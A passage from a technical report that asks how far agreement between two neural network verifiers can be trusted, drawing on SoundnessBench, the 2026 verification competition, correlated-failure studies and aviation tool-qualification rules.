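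| Zonotope | $\lambda z - \lambda l$ | $\lambda z$ |
| Approximate star | $\lambda(z - l)$ | both $0$ and $z$ |

CROWN, the zonotope and the star use the same upper line, so all three gave the same upper limit of 3 on the small worked network, where only the upper lines mattered. The zonotope's lower line is the CROWN line with $\alpha$ fixed at $\lambda$, and the star's two lower lines are the CROWN lines with $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, NNenum's developers likewise compare their single-line bounds to "the DeepPoly method or the CROWN approach".

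This overlap is not very worrying for ReLU, because the formula fits on one line and anyone can check it by drawing the graph. An error is much more likely in the code that computes $l$ and $u$, or in how a tool handles a less common layer. In those cases, it matters whether two tools run the same code or only use the same formula.

### People and benchmarks

Two pairs of tools share developers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook work on both nnenum and Vibecheck. The same four people make up the NNV and n2v teams, and they describe n2v as a successor to NNV, reimplemented in Python. Rewriting a tool in another language, with another linear programming solver, can expose coding mistakes in the original. It is much less likely to expose a misunderstanding of the theory, because the same people would bring it to both programs.

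NNV and nnenum, whose developers have different affiliations, also share a method called ImageStar for pushing star sets through convolutional layers. The paper that introduced it has four authors, including Bak and NNV's Taylor Johnson.

The developers also write many of the tests. Of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, 13 come from people who entered a tool in 2026, including seven from the alpha-beta-CROWN team. That team chose the queries on CIFAR100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers after removing the ones that a plain CROWN calculation could prove. This filter keeps the benchmarks challenging, but if a bug in the CROWN code gave a false proof on a candidate query, the filter would remove that query before any other verifier could refute the proof.

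Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, also used alpha-beta-CROWN to build his benchmark of networks trained to be robust. For each of six networks, he ran the verifier on 10,000 queries, sorted the queries by how long it took, and drew ten from across the range, including some on which it had timed out. The queries' difficulty was therefore measured with only one tool. Teams also tune their verifiers on public benchmarks that stay largely the same from year to year, so several verifiers can end up well tested on the same networks, with the same gaps in their testing.

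### SoundnessBench: planting violations that attacks miss

The clearest evidence of a common-cause error comes from SoundnessBench. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify a few inputs chosen in advance and resist attacks everywhere else. If a verifier returns UNSAT on a query that covers one of those inputs, we know it is wrong without running a second verifier.

Each network comes with 20 random points, each labelled with one of two classes and surrounded by a box with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ or $0.5$. Ten of the boxes contain a planted violating input near a corner, with every coordinate at least 98% of the way from the centre to the edge. The other ten have no planted violation, so that a developer could not pass by never returning UNSAT. The inputs have between 10 and 75 numbers, and the networks cover nine architectures, including convolutional networks, fully connected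 networks and a vision transformer.

The training loss had two conflicting parts. One raised the wrong class's score above the right one's at the planted input, but only up to a margin of 0.01, because a clear-cut violation is easy to find. The other trained the network to classify correctly under attack. Training on each round's new attacks undid what the network had learned from older ones, so the researchers trained on the attacks of the last 300 rounds together. On the architecture where they tested these choices, using only the latest attack left no hidden violations, and dropping the margin left at most 1.2 out of ten on average.

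They then tried to find the planted inputs with an attack using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. They kept only the queries where both failed, which left 206 of the 260 planted violations. On two networks they measured, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from a point that the network classifies correctly, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

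### What the verifiers did with them

Zhou and colleagues gave the queries to four verifiers with a time limit of 100 seconds. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits neurons and one that splits the input box, and tested two versions of Marabou. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Network (planted violations) | alpha-beta-CROWN, neurons / input | NeuralSAT, neurons / input | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
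|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ (1) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pooling, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ (9) | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh (10) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, smaller input (10) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | unsupported | 9 | unsupported |
| Vision transformer, larger input (10) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | unsupported | 10 | unsupported |
| The other 21 networks (166) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
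| False proofs in total | 10 / 7 | 10 / 4 | 0 | 29 | 0 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned false proofs on exactly the same ten queries when they split neurons. A user who cross-checked one against the other would have seen them agree and accepted all ten false proofs.

The cause was in auto_LiRPA's code for average-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average inside the window at each stop. The window's width is the kernel size, and the distance between stops is the stride. The code was correct only when the two were equal, so that the windows never overlapped. When they differed, it produced unsound bounds without warning.

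A small example shows how an assumption like this can lead to a false proof. Take five values $v_1, \dots, v_5$ between 0 and 1, a window of width 3 and a stride of 1. The three averages add up to

$$y = \frac{v_1 + 2v_2 + 3v_3 + 2v_4 + v_5}{3},$$

which reaches 3 when every value is 1. Code that assumes the windows don't overlap might count each value only once, and would then compute a limit of 5/3. It would "prove" that $y$ cannot reach 2. Branching cannot repair this, because every branch gets its bounds from the same code. The actual fault may have differed in detail, but NeuralSAT's clause learning and alpha-beta-CROWN's search gave no protection against it.

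Zhou and colleagues passed their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the corrected version. The one fix worked for both, which is good evidence that they shared a single fault.

A less closely related verifier might have caught the bug, but PyRAT could not have contradicted the false proofs because it reached no verdict on any query about the average-pooling networks. A user who required two UNSAT verdicts would have rejected the false proofs, but also every correct proof about those networks. Marabou might have done better. Both versions found 25% of the planted violations on these networks, averaged over four networks, one of which had no violations left. That average is possible only if Marabou found every violation on one network and none on the others. If that network was one of the two in the table, a cross-check would have exposed the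 bug there.

Marabou's developers suspect that its 29 false proofs come from the way it interacts with Gurobi's engine for quadratic programs, but they have not found the specific cause. Because many verifiers call this commercial solver, the fault could be another kind of common-cause error. The experiment gives no sign that it affected the other verifiers, but this is not a strong test, because alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved nothing on the tanh and transformer networks, even on queries without planted violations.

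### How sensitive is the test?

A clean result on SoundnessBench is limited evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see when the benchmark would expose the errors. In one experiment, they shrank the input box and all the intermediate bounds by a chosen fraction. On the four networks they tried, no false proof appeared until the fraction reached between 26% and 50%. In another, the verifiers randomly discarded some of the branches they created, and the benchmark revealed no error until they discarded 38% or more.

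That is a large error to miss, because shrinking the box by even 3% pushes the planted inputs outside it. A verifier with that bug checks the wrong region. It most likely ran out of time before it could prove anything, so it gave no false proofs. The same caution applies to PyRAT, which proved at most 45% of the queries without planted violations on any architecture, and often far fewer.

The two tools also produced their first false proofs at nearly the same fractions, which never differed by more than 0.02. This would be expected if both tools compute almost the same bounds, though the networks themselves may explain part of it.

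### The competition versions

The alpha-beta-CROWN team entered new versions of SoundnessBench in the competition. In 2025 the benchmark had 50 queries. Its proposers said that every query had a violation and that an UNSAT verdict would probably indicate a bug. Alpha-beta-CROWN reported violations on all 50. NeuralSAT returned UNSAT on 12 and CORA on 18, and the competition's strict scoring counted all 30 verdicts as correct proofs.

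Near-miss witnesses probably account for this. Only that year's more lenient scoring counted them against UNSAT verdicts, and it gave NeuralSAT exactly 12 more errors and CORA exactly 18 more, so the extra errors were most likely the same verdicts. All 30 proofs were false if the planted violations were real, but if rounding created the violations, the proofs may have been right and the proposers' claim too strong. CORA doesn't use auto_LiRPA, so that library can't explain both tools' verdicts.

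The 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks, and its description no longer states that all of them have violations. Five tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, each received credit for 14 proofs. NeuralSAT had eight counted errors and alpha-beta-CROWN had one, so the two tools can share an error on at most one query.

Across the whole regular track, alpha-beta-CROWN was right on at least 93 of the 94 queries that NeuralSAT got wrong. SuperSimple made 14 errors on SAT ReLU, where the other two tools that use auto_LiRPA solved all 100 queries. So tools can share a library without sharing every error. But the count is biased in the library's favour. If two strong tools make the same error, it goes undetected unless a third tool finds a witness, so the competition mostly records errors they don't share.

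### The parser and the judge

Until recently each team wrote its own parser for property files. Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so the tools accepted subtly different files. Two sound verifiers could disagree only because they had read the property differently. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and strict typing, and comes with parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track included a version in the new format, and the organisers want to move to it completely next year.

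Common parsers should remove many spurious disagreements, but they also give the verifiers a shared source of error. If a parser turned `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))` into its opposite, every tool that used it would check the wrong property, and their verdicts would still agree. The 2014 pair ProB and pyB shared a parser and so had this weakness.

As an easy precaution while both formats exist, one verifier can read the old file with its own parser and the other can read the new file with the common parser. Agate, for example, still has a custom parser, although in 2026 it could not handle strict inequalities. This does not protect against a mistake in the script that wrote both files, so a person should still read the property.

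The competition's judge is a shared part too. Its organisers replay every witness in ONNX Runtime, and nnenum relies on the same program to pass its star sets through linear layers. It is a convenient approach. For a linear layer $L$,

$$L(c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k) = L(c) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \big(L(v_i) - L(0)\big),$$

so a tool can move a whole star through the layer by running the layer on the centre, on each direction and on zero. It needs no code of its own for convolutions or unusual padding.

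If ONNX Runtime had a fault in one layer type, nnenum could give a false proof. Another verifier with a valid witness would then fail the replay, which also uses ONNX Runtime, and would lose 150 points while nnenum kept its ten. But if the network will be deployed on ONNX Runtime, the "faulty" output is what the network will produce, so nnenum's dependence on it is an advantage. A user who plans to deploy on other software should replay witnesses there too.

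A change in the shared rules may also explain a rise in errors on safeNLP. NeuralSAT and nnenum had no errors there in 2025, according to the tables of Kaulen and colleagues, but in 2026 NeuralSAT had 86 and nnenum had 54. NeuralSAT's listed code version was the same in both years, so a change to its own code is an unlikely cause. Between the two rounds, the queries changed somewhat, the new file format was introduced, and the organisers stopped tolerating witnesses that lie slightly outside the input box. Of the 662 queries with violations, NeuralSAT missed credit on 89 and nnenum on 83, so all their errors could be witnesses that failed the stricter check. That seems likelier than a wave of false proofs, though confirming it would require checking the individual result files.

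### Frameworks that translate one query for many tools

Some programs let a user write a query once and send it to several verifiers. One of them, DNNV, is a natural basis for a cross-check, but the set of verifiers it supports is dated. Vehicle's documentation marks nine verifiers as supported by DNNV, including Marabou, nnenum, ERAN and Neurify. Of these, only nnenum entered the 2026 competition. The documentation does not mark NNV or alpha-beta-CROWN as supported. CAISAR, a platform from CEA-List, the institute that developed PyRAT, also passes one specification to several verifiers.

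These frameworks save a lot of work and prevent separate translation mistakes for each tool, but a mistake in the framework affects every verifier run through it. To avoid this, a user could run one verifier through the framework and give the other the original files directly. DNNV also adds to the overlap among developers, since its lead author, David Shriver, wrote Agate, and another author, Matthew Dwyer, helped develop NeuralSAT.

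### Does an AI-written verifier count as independent?

An AI model wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. Bak and Wehbe used Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8, and Bak described the work in "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding" (July 2026). The competition entry lists bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, integer programming, slope tuning in the style of alpha-CROWN, and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that the developers call "maybe new".

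Vibecheck's code is separate from that of the other verifiers. Its entry names no bounding library, so a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA would not automatically affect it. Vibecheck also solved every query on safeNLP and ACAS Xu, where errors were counted against nnenum, so the two tools did not share the same faults on those benchmarks despite having the same supervisors.

Nearly every technique on Vibecheck's list comes from an existing verifier, and a model trained on public text and code has probably seen papers about those verifiers and perhaps their source code. It could reproduce a mistake from one of them without importing any files, and a dependency list would not reveal this. The risk grows if people use the same model to write both verifiers in a pair, because it may misunderstand a layer in the same way both times.

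If developers keep asking the model to correct such a tool until its verdicts match alpha-beta-CROWN's on the public benchmarks, they remove many bugs but also fit the tool to alpha-beta-CROWN's answers. Later agreement between the two on similar queries would then be weaker evidence than it looks. Testing on queries whose answers are known in advance, as in SAT ReLU, avoids this.

The competition record can't settle the question, because a tool with no counted errors has no errors to compare. A direct test would be to have a model write several verifiers from the same specification, run them on planted violations, and count how often they fail on the same query. Knight and Leveson ran a similar experiment with human programmers. Until someone does this for verifiers, it seems reasonable to treat Vibecheck as separate code built on shared ideas, much like Bright.

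### Comparing pairs

Alpha-beta-CROWN received credit for the most proofs in 2026, so it is a natural first verifier. The table compares candidates for the second. The last column divides each candidate's credited proofs by alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,982. This ratio is an upper bound on the share of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs that the candidate could have confirmed, since the two may have proved different queries.

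| Second tool | What it shares with alpha-beta-CROWN | Share it could confirm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | auto_LiRPA, PyTorch | 27% |
| NeuralSAT | auto_LiRPA, PyTorch, Gurobi | 83% |
| Bright | CROWN algorithms, Gurobi | 52% |
| Vibecheck | slope tuning, Gurobi | 98% |
| PyRAT | upper line for ReLU | 80% |
| CORA | upper line for ReLU | 44% |
| NNV | upper line for ReLU | 52% |

All of these pairs also read the same network file and usually the same property file.

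NeuralSAT is a poor choice for cross-checking alpha-beta-CROWN, despite its high coverage. It searches differently, so it can catch errors in how alpha-beta-CROWN splits cases or discards branches. But it gives very little protection against wrong bounds, which led to the ten false proofs on the average-pooling networks.

PyRAT looks like the best general choice on this evidence. It covers almost as much as NeuralSAT, uses zonotopes, comes from a team with no visible overlap, and has no stated library or solver in common. Its developers also claim that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, which would make the two verdicts differ usefully. The closed source is a drawback because users have to take the absence of shared parts on trust.

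NNV shares about as little, but its probabilistic mode only estimates the answer, which makes it a weak cross-check even without shared code. In 2025 NNV returned UNSAT on 190 of the 200 CIFAR100 queries, while alpha-beta-CROWN received credit for violations on 29. These total 219, so the tools contradicted each other on at least 19 queries. Under the more tolerant scoring that year, NNV had exactly 19 errors. The probabilistic mode most likely produced those errors.

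For some networks, there is hardly any choice of second verifier. One 2026 benchmark, lsnc_relu, concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of its 80 queries, and no other tool proved any. The other 12 queries have violations, of which NNV found nine and PyRAT eight. A user who wants to cross-check an alpha-beta-CROWN proof for a network like this can therefore only use Vibecheck, and has to accept whatever the two tools have in common.

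## How much does agreement between two verifiers prove?

A second UNSAT verdict adds more evidence if the second tool can answer often, and less if it is likely to repeat the first tool's mistake. The competition results give a fairly good measure of how often the tools can answer. The chance of a repeated mistake is much harder to measure, and most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments on ordinary software.

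### How many proofs get a second verdict?

The per-benchmark results of Ladner and colleagues narrow the earlier upper limits on how many of alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,982 proofs each other tool could have confirmed, such as 80% for PyRAT. On 13 of the 24 benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN solved every query, so it also proved every query that another tool proved, and the overlap is the other tool's count. On the remaining 11, we can calculate a minimum overlap. For example, TinyImageNet has 200 queries, and 39 have known violations, so the property holds on at most 161. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 139 and PyRAT proved 75, for a total of 214, so at least 53 queries were proved by both.

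| Second tool | Proofs shared on the 13 fully solved benchmarks (of 1,298) | Share of all 1,982 proofs confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 1,286 | 88–98% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,113 | 74–83% |
| PyRAT | 1,124 | 71–80% |
| NNV | 747 | 49–52% |
| Bright | 717 | 47–52% |
| CORA | 753 | 43–44% |
| nnenum | 612 | 33–34% |

The ranges ignore borderline queries on which opposite verdicts both earned points, but those should be few.

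An average confirmation rate of about 75% is a poor predictor for any particular network. PyRAT confirmed all 45 of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs on collins_rul_cnn but none of its 68 on lsnc_relu. Even the way a network is written matters. The Relusplitter benchmark includes networks that its proposers rewrote to have more unstable ReLUs while computing the same function. PyRAT confirmed 70 of the 96 proofs there, and n2v confirmed nine.

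A user who can choose from several tools can cross-check more queries than one with a fixed pair. König calculated, for each verifier in a group, how many queries would go unsolved without it. No other tool solved those queries, so the sum of these counts is the number of queries with only one verdict. For the five CPU-based tools on handwritten digits, the counts are 23, 20, 26, 18 and 16, a total of 103 out of the 1,913 queries that any tool solved. The other 95% had at least two verdicts, even though only 42 queries were solved by all five tools. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 158 of 972 solved queries had a single verdict.

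More computing time would not close all of these gaps. Each of the five tools failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 queries because of an unsupported network structure or an undefined error. Giving nnenum ten times as much memory on the digit networks mostly turned its out-of-memory failures into timeouts.

### What does the second run cost?

Running a second verifier on easy queries takes little time if the user picks a fast one. For the first ten ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 results, alpha-beta-CROWN needed about 18 seconds in total, PyRAT 14 and NNV 272. On hard queries, the second verifier often runs until the time limit without returning a verdict.

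*Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) gives better figures for the compute that cross-checking needs. It describes a software package from Leiden University that installs, tunes and runs several verifiers together. Spek gave alpha-beta-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and Oval-BaB the same queries, first one tool at a time and then as parallel portfolios. The portfolios never compare answers, but the results for the separate tools show how much compute a comparison would have used.

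| | 2,500 digit queries | 3,300 CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN alone | 2,401 solved, 15 hours | 2,818 solved, 47 hours |
| nnenum alone | 2,359 solved, 17 hours | 599 solved, 226 hours |
| Portfolio | 2,408 solved, 10 hours | 2,870 solved, 42 hours |

On the digit networks, running alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum one after the other would take 32 hours, about twice as long as alpha-beta-CROWN alone and three times as long as the portfolio. Nnenum would provide a second verdict for at least 2,260 (94%) of alpha-beta-CROWN's verdicts. On CIFAR-10, the same pair would take 273 hours, and nnenum would provide a second verdict for at most 21%. It returned errors on 82% of the CIFAR-10 queries, which account for nearly all the queries it failed to solve.

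Portfolio studies are easy to misread here, because they reward the opposite of what a cross-check needs. If tools A and B solve the sets of queries $A$ and $B$, a portfolio solves $A \cup B$ and a cross-check compares answers on $A \cap B$. The sizes are linked by

$$|A \cap B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cup B|.$$

If the number of queries each verifier solves alone is fixed, each extra query solved by combining them in a portfolio means one fewer that both solve and that can be cross-checked. König reports that VeriNet and nnenum solved 1,799 and 1,754 digit queries alone, and 1,817 as a portfolio with half the time each. They therefore had at most 1,736 solved queries in common. The portfolio's gain of only 18 queries over VeriNet alone is disappointing, but it suggests a large overlap, which is good for cross-checking.

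Running one tool under two configurations would be the easiest arrangement. Cotino (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*, tried portfolios of differently tuned nnenum copies on digit networks and found no gain in speed. The copies also share nearly all their code, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the code has no bugs. Cotino also found a bug that stopped Auto-Verify from running portfolios with the correct configurations. A similar bug in a cross-checking script could run the same program twice and report perfect agreement, so the script should record which program, version and settings produced each verdict.

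The computing for a second run is cheap for most purposes. König's study used about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year to run eight verifiers on 79 networks. At the cloud prices he quotes, $0.0464 an hour for a small CPU machine and $2.176 for a GPU machine, that comes to roughly $25,000. The study covered about 71,000 queries, so running each one through several tools cost around 35 cents. For a safety-critical system, the larger cost is probably the engineer's time in getting the second tool to accept the network.

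### Programs written separately still fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment on shared errors, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Multiversion programming means having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a vote on the output. Reliability estimates at the time often assumed that the versions fail independently. If each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000, independence predicts that both fail on one in a million.

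Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a Pascal program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

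The versions were reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was about 0.07%, and the worst version failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The test statistic, 100.5, implies that if the versions had failed independently, about 126 inputs would have had joint failures. Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

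One of the shared faults closely resembles the verifier problem. The specification asked for comparisons between angles, but several students independently compared the cosines of the angles instead. This was a reasonable shortcut, since the two are equivalent in exact arithmetic. With the limited precision that the specification required, the two comparisons sometimes gave different answers, and the students' programs failed on the same inputs.

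In the published counts, averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while a single version failed on about 700 on average. So when one version fails, a randomly chosen second version has about a 1.9% chance of failing on the same input, and comparing the two would expose at least 98% of failures. If versions failed independently, comparing them would expose about 99.95%.

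Shared failures can be harder to detect in verifiers than in these programs. Each version produced 241 true-or-false outputs, so two versions that failed on the same input could still give different outputs, which a comparison would detect. When a violating input exists, the only wrong verdict a verifier can give is UNSAT, so two verifiers that are both wrong always agree.

The experiment drew strong criticism, particularly from Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed multiversion programming. They objected that the programmers were students, that they all used the same language, and that the development process lacked the discipline the method requires. A small problem with an obvious structure also leaves little room for different designs.

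Knight and Leveson answered the criticisms in a 1990 reply. They aimed to test the assumption of independence, and a single careful counterexample is enough to show that nobody can take it for granted. Some of the students also had professional experience. A stricter process might well reduce the number of faults, but it would not make the remaining ones independent. A later NASA-sponsored experiment with 20 versions from four universities again found that versions failed together more often than chance predicts.

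The reply is convincing on independence, but it does not show that the 1.9% figure applies to any other kind of program. Knight and Leveson themselves warned against generalising from one application. Neural network verifiers differ more in their mathematics than 27 solutions to the same student assignment, which should make them less likely to fail together. But unlike the student programs, they share libraries, solvers and authors.

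### Hard queries make errors coincide

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why separately developed programs don't fail independently. Even if the developers share no code and never communicate, their programs' failures will be correlated if some inputs are harder than others.

Take a query for which a violating input exists. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a verifier gives a false proof on it, if someone picks that verifier at random from all those that might have been developed. Separate development means that, on this one query, two such verifiers err independently, so both err with probability $\theta^2$. Averaging over all such queries, each verifier errs with probability $E[\theta]$ and both err with probability $E[\theta^2]$. The variance of $\theta$ is by definition $E[\theta^2] - E[\theta]^2$, so

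$$P(\text{both err}) = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If two verifiers erred independently, they would both be wrong on a query with probability $E[\theta]^2$, where $\theta$ is the probability that a given query fools a verifier. The true probability exceeds this by the variance of $\theta$, so the two are equal only if every query is equally likely to fool a verifier. Otherwise the true probability is higher, because both verifiers are more likely to err on the hard queries.

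Suppose that on 99% of these queries $\theta$ is 0.0001, and that on the other 1% it is 0.1. The hard ones might involve an unusual layer type or a witness that sits exactly on the boundary. Then

$$E[\theta] = 0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0011,$$

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.99 \times 0.0001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0001.$$

If the two verifiers' errors were independent, their joint error rate would be about 0.0000012. The true rate, 0.0001, is about 83 times higher. The chance that the second verifier repeats a given false proof is $0.0001 / 0.0011$, or about 9%, so it catches about 91% of false proofs rather than the 99.9% expected under independence. Nearly all the shared errors come from the hard 1%, which accounts for 91% of each verifier's false proofs.

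The probabilities in this example are invented, and nobody has measured $\theta$ for real verifiers. The 2026 results do show that each tool's errors cluster on particular benchmarks. This is consistent with some queries being hard, but a single tool's cluster may instead come from a bug unique to that tool.

The formula also describes an average pair. A particular pair can do much better or worse, and in Knight and Leveson's data many pairs never failed together. The formula assumes that the two tools err independently on a given query. Tools that share a library violate this assumption, so the result is too optimistic for them.

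### Different methods can have different hard queries

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same pool of possible programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) extended the model to developers who deliberately use different methods. A query that is hard for a tool based on linear bounds may be easy for one based on star sets, so each query now has two error chances, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Both tools err with probability

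$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two tools can fail together less often than independent tools would. This happens when method B is reliable exactly where method A is weak.

In the example, suppose that each method still has a hard 1%, with the same error chances as before, and vary only how far the two hard sets overlap:

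| Hard queries of the two methods | Both err | False proofs caught |
|---|---|---|
| the same 1% | 0.0001 | 90.9% |
| half in common | 0.00005 | 95.4% |
| none in common | 0.0000002 | 99.98% |
| (independence, for comparison) | 0.0000012 | 99.9% |

In each case, both tools have an individual error rate of 0.0011. The quality of the cross-check therefore depends on how much the tools overlap, which their individual error rates don't measure. Even a 50% overlap is enough to lose most of the benefit.

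Different methods are at least never a bad bet on average. Since $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ cannot be negative,

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\right),$$

so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of two A-type tools and two B-type tools. This is the best theoretical argument for pairing alpha-beta-CROWN with a zonotope or star-set verifier. It doesn't say how large the gain is, and some difficulties cut across methods. An ambiguous padding rule in a convolutional layer, or a witness that depends on rounding, could trip up any tool, whatever sets it propagates.

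### Missing answers fall in the worst place

The two models assume that both tools always return a verdict. Verifiers often don't, and the queries on which they time out are likely to be the hard ones.

In the earlier case where both tools have the same hard 1% of queries, suppose the second tool reaches a verdict on 95% of ordinary queries and 30% of hard ones, and its chance of error when it answers is unchanged. Although it answers 94% of queries overall, it contradicts only about 33% of the first tool's false proofs, because most of those are on hard queries, where it usually reaches no verdict.

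The lenient rule, which accepts any proof that the second tool does not contradict, lets through 67% of the false proofs. The strict rule, which requires two UNSAT verdicts, lets through only about 3%. If the second tool is equally slow on hard queries where the property holds, the strict rule also rejects about 70% of the correct proofs on those queries. Even so, high coverage does not justify using the lenient rule.

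The effect of one agreement can be put in a single formula. Let $\beta$ be the chance that the second tool also returns UNSAT when the first tool's proof is false, and let $c$ be the chance that it returns UNSAT when the proof is correct. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of a false proof after agreement} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

With $\beta = 0.09$, as in the Eckhardt and Lee example, and $c = 0.8$, about the best PyRAT could have managed against alpha-beta-CROWN in 2026, agreement cuts the odds that a proof is false by a factor of about nine. A chance of one in 1,000 falls to about one in 9,000. If the two verifiers failed independently, it would fall to about one in 700,000. If Knight and Leveson's average pair of programs were a fair guide and both verifiers always answered, the factor would be about 54.

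These factors don't apply when two tools share the faulty part. A bug in auto_LiRPA's average pooling gave alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT the same ten false proofs, so $\beta$ on those queries was 1.

### Why comparison works so well for compilers

The practical record is much more encouraging than the theory. For decades, programmers have compared independently written tools on the same inputs. This technique, called differential testing, finds many serious bugs.

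The standard example is Csmith, a generator of random C programs described by Xuejun Yang and colleagues in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Csmith avoids constructs whose meaning the C standard leaves undefined, so its programs should behave the same under every correct compiler. Each program prints a checksum of its variables when it finishes. The researchers built each program with several compilers and looked for a checksum that differed from the rest. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

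They also looked for cases in which most of the compilers were wrong in the same way, which Knight and Leveson's result gives reason to fear, but never found one. They suggested that the compilers differed enough internally to make such cases rare.

Solvers for logical formulas are a closer comparison, because they too answer SAT, UNSAT or unknown. In 2020, Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su built a tester called OpFuzz. It takes an existing formula, swaps one operator for another of the same type, such as $\le$ for $<$, and gives the result to two mature, widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4. In about a year they reported 1,092 bugs, and the developers confirmed 819 as distinct.

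This record supports comparing verifiers to find their bugs. It gives less support to trusting a proof just because two verifiers agree on it.

A compiler test almost always produces an answer that can be compared. If a generated program runs too long, the tester loses little by discarding it and generating another. A safety engineer can't replace a query about a particular network with an easier one, so if the second verifier times out, that query is not cross-checked.

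Wrong checksums can also take billions of values, so two compilers with different bugs will hardly ever print the same wrong one. The absence of wrong majorities is therefore less surprising, and less relevant to tools whose false proofs all reach the same verdict. The solver results avoid this problem because two solvers that are both wrong about whether a formula is SAT or UNSAT must give the same answer. But the count of 819 bugs can't include any on which both solvers gave the same wrong verdict, since the comparison only finds disagreements. The same research group also developed semantic fusion, which builds formulas whose answers are known in advance, so a wrong answer can be detected without a second solver. It found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, 29 of them soundness bugs.

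The scale of testing is probably the most useful thing to carry over. A comparison campaign can run thousands of generated networks, each small enough for most tools to finish, through every available verifier. Small networks can expose many of the relevant bugs, judging by the competition disputes that DelBugV shrank to networks of about a dozen neurons. Every disagreement leads to a repair, which makes errors on similar queries less likely for later users. But rounding errors that build up over many layers, or faults that appear only when a GPU runs out of memory and splits its work, might never occur in such small tests. Catching those requires comparing verdicts on the full network, where a second verdict is hardest to get.

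## What credit do certification standards give to dissimilar tools?

Certification credit is a certification authority's agreement that a piece of evidence, such as two matching UNSAT verdicts, satisfies one of a standard's objectives. Aviation practice gives very little credit for a second verifier, while the standards for road vehicles and industrial equipment name a second tool as a legitimate safeguard.

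The main aviation documents are DO-178C, which covers airborne software, and DO-330, which covers the tools engineers use to write and check that software. RTCA, a US standards body, published both in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes equivalent texts as ED-12C and ED-215. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recognises them as an acceptable way to meet the airworthiness rules. Applicants may use another way if it is equally safe and EASA approves it.

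### Why an unchecked tool needs qualification

Section 12.2 of DO-178C requires the applicant to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that its output can be trusted. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as code generators, because they can insert an error. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that can only fail to detect an error. Criterion 2 applies if the applicant also uses the tool's output to justify dropping or reducing some other activity, and criterion 3 applies otherwise.

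The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where its effect would be minor.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

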